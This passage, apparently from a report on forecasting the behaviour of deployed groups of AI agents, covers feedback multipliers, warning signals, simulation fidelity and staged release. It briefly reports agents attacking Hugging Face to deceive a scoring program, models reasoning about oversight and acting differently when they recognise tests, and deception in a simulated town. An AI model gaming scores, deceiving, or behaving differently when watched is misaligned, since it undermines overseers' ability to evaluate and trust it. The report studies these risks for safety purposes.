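| 8 | 0.7 | 2.0σ² | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 5.3σ² | 6.6 |

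An operator who knows nothing about the agents' instructions could still notice that the daily totals fluctuate more widely and take longer to return to normal.

The signal can also be false, because if suppliers start changing their prices more often, σ² and the variance of x both rise although g stays the same. With only 30 days of data, an estimate of g near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is hard to distinguish from 0.9.

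Some transitions happen without warning. If the company expands the group from five agents to fifteen overnight, g jumps from 0.4 to 1.4 without passing through the values in between. A single large shock can also push a system out of its basin even when its recovery from small disturbances looks normal. Rising autocorrelation, the usual warning sign, does not appear when agents overshoot, as the programs that chose between two servers did. As their reactions grow stronger, the multiplier approaches −1, so the autocorrelation falls towards −1 while the variance rises.

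Even a fairly good signal produces mostly false alarms if transitions are rare. Suppose a transition follows one month in 100, and the signal precedes 80% of transitions but also appears in 10% of the months that no transition follows. In 1,000 months, the signal gives 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and misses 2 transitions, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. An alarm may then justify a closer look at the logs, but hardly shutting the system down.

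### What breaks a forecast

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the test in the ways that matter. This is hard to ensure for agents that use tools, because their actions depend on files, websites and services that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent use the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When a judging model compared pairs of real and simulated records of coding work, it at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model received the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about the level of guessing. The judge was also a language model, so it may have missed differences that would affect an agent.

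Simulated people are harder to check. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Ju, Williams and colleagues, 2024) proposes comparing language-model agents with a simple formula they are supposed to follow. In one such formula, each person adopts the average opinion of acquaintances whose views are close enough to their own. The method turns numerical opinions into text, has the model update them, turns the text back into numbers, and measures the distance from the formula's answer. Some prompts came close, but small changes in wording, or even in blank spaces, altered the results. The 76-point drop in cooperation after a change of format is a later example of the same problem.

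Ju and colleagues conclude that, without a reference model, nobody can know in advance what a seemingly meaningless change will do. This criticism is weaker when the simulated agents are the ones a company will deploy, with the same prompts, because their sensitivity to format is then part of what the forecaster wants to measure. The criticism still applies fully to the simulated customers and employees those agents deal with.

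The system may also change after the test. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour varied more while a single model was deployed than it did between successive models. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. A forecast can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. When many agents in a group share a model, one update changes all of them at once.

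Agents may behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. In tests for scheming and cheating, the tested model reasoned about its oversight in 62–76% of runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In conversations continued from real ones, all three measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. In an extreme case, agents attacked Hugging Face to deceive a scoring program.

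Finally, people and agents may react to the forecast itself. Suppose the purchasing agents can read the predicted chance q of an early shortage, and a higher q makes them buy sooner, making the true chance 0.13 + 0.6q. Publishing the original 13% raises the true chance to about 21%. A forecaster who knows this reaction can solve q = 0.13 + 0.6q and publish 32.5%, which will be correct. But sometimes no correct forecast exists. Suppose a manager adds money whenever q exceeds 30%, which cuts the chance to 5%, and otherwise does nothing, which leaves it at 40%. Every published number is then wrong, though the manager may still find the warning useful.

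### Simulation, staged release and limits

Researchers disagree more about where to focus than about these weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues call for more open-ended simulations of interacting agents, and for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. These studies matter at least as much as the simulations, because a richer simulation has more details that can be wrong. Williams and colleagues show how to do such a study for single replies. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of a large group of interacting agents, with forecasts fixed before deployment and checked afterwards.

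Running more simulations also does little to reveal the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If all such failures occurred in an identifiable 1% of conversations, testing only those would be 100 times as efficient. The method does not work if the failures occur in conversations that nobody considered risky, or if a new tool makes possible a failure that no earlier conversation could trigger.

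*Staged release* means giving a system to a few users first, observing it, and then expanding access. Forecasters can then observe the system in the real world instead of a simulation, and use the early part of a process to predict the rest. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of an unwanted answer during deployment, as a gauge of how close the model is to producing one.

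A group of agents, though, can succeed in a small stage and still fail when it is enlarged. With eight purchasing agents the multiplier is 0.7, so rushes die out. With sixteen it is 1.5, and rushes grow until the money is gone. An operator who only counted failures in the first stage would find none and miss the risk. Measuring the multiplier would give 0.3 with four agents, 0.5 with six and 0.7 with eight, a linear trend that reaches 1 with eleven. The trend may not stay linear, so the group should grow by one or two agents at a time near that threshold.

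Each stage of a release must also last long enough for slowly developing problems to appear, such as the deception in Emergence World's Claude town. Staged release does not protect against harm that occurs before release, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Some limits, such as an enforced spending cap, work even when every prediction is wrong, but only against the harms they were written for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* favours several layers of safeguards, since any one of them can fail. Limits combine particularly well with staged release, because they can keep the losses from a bad trial to a level the operator can bear. A company that can afford to lose $20,000 could give its first purchasing agents a budget of that amount without predicting how they would spend it.
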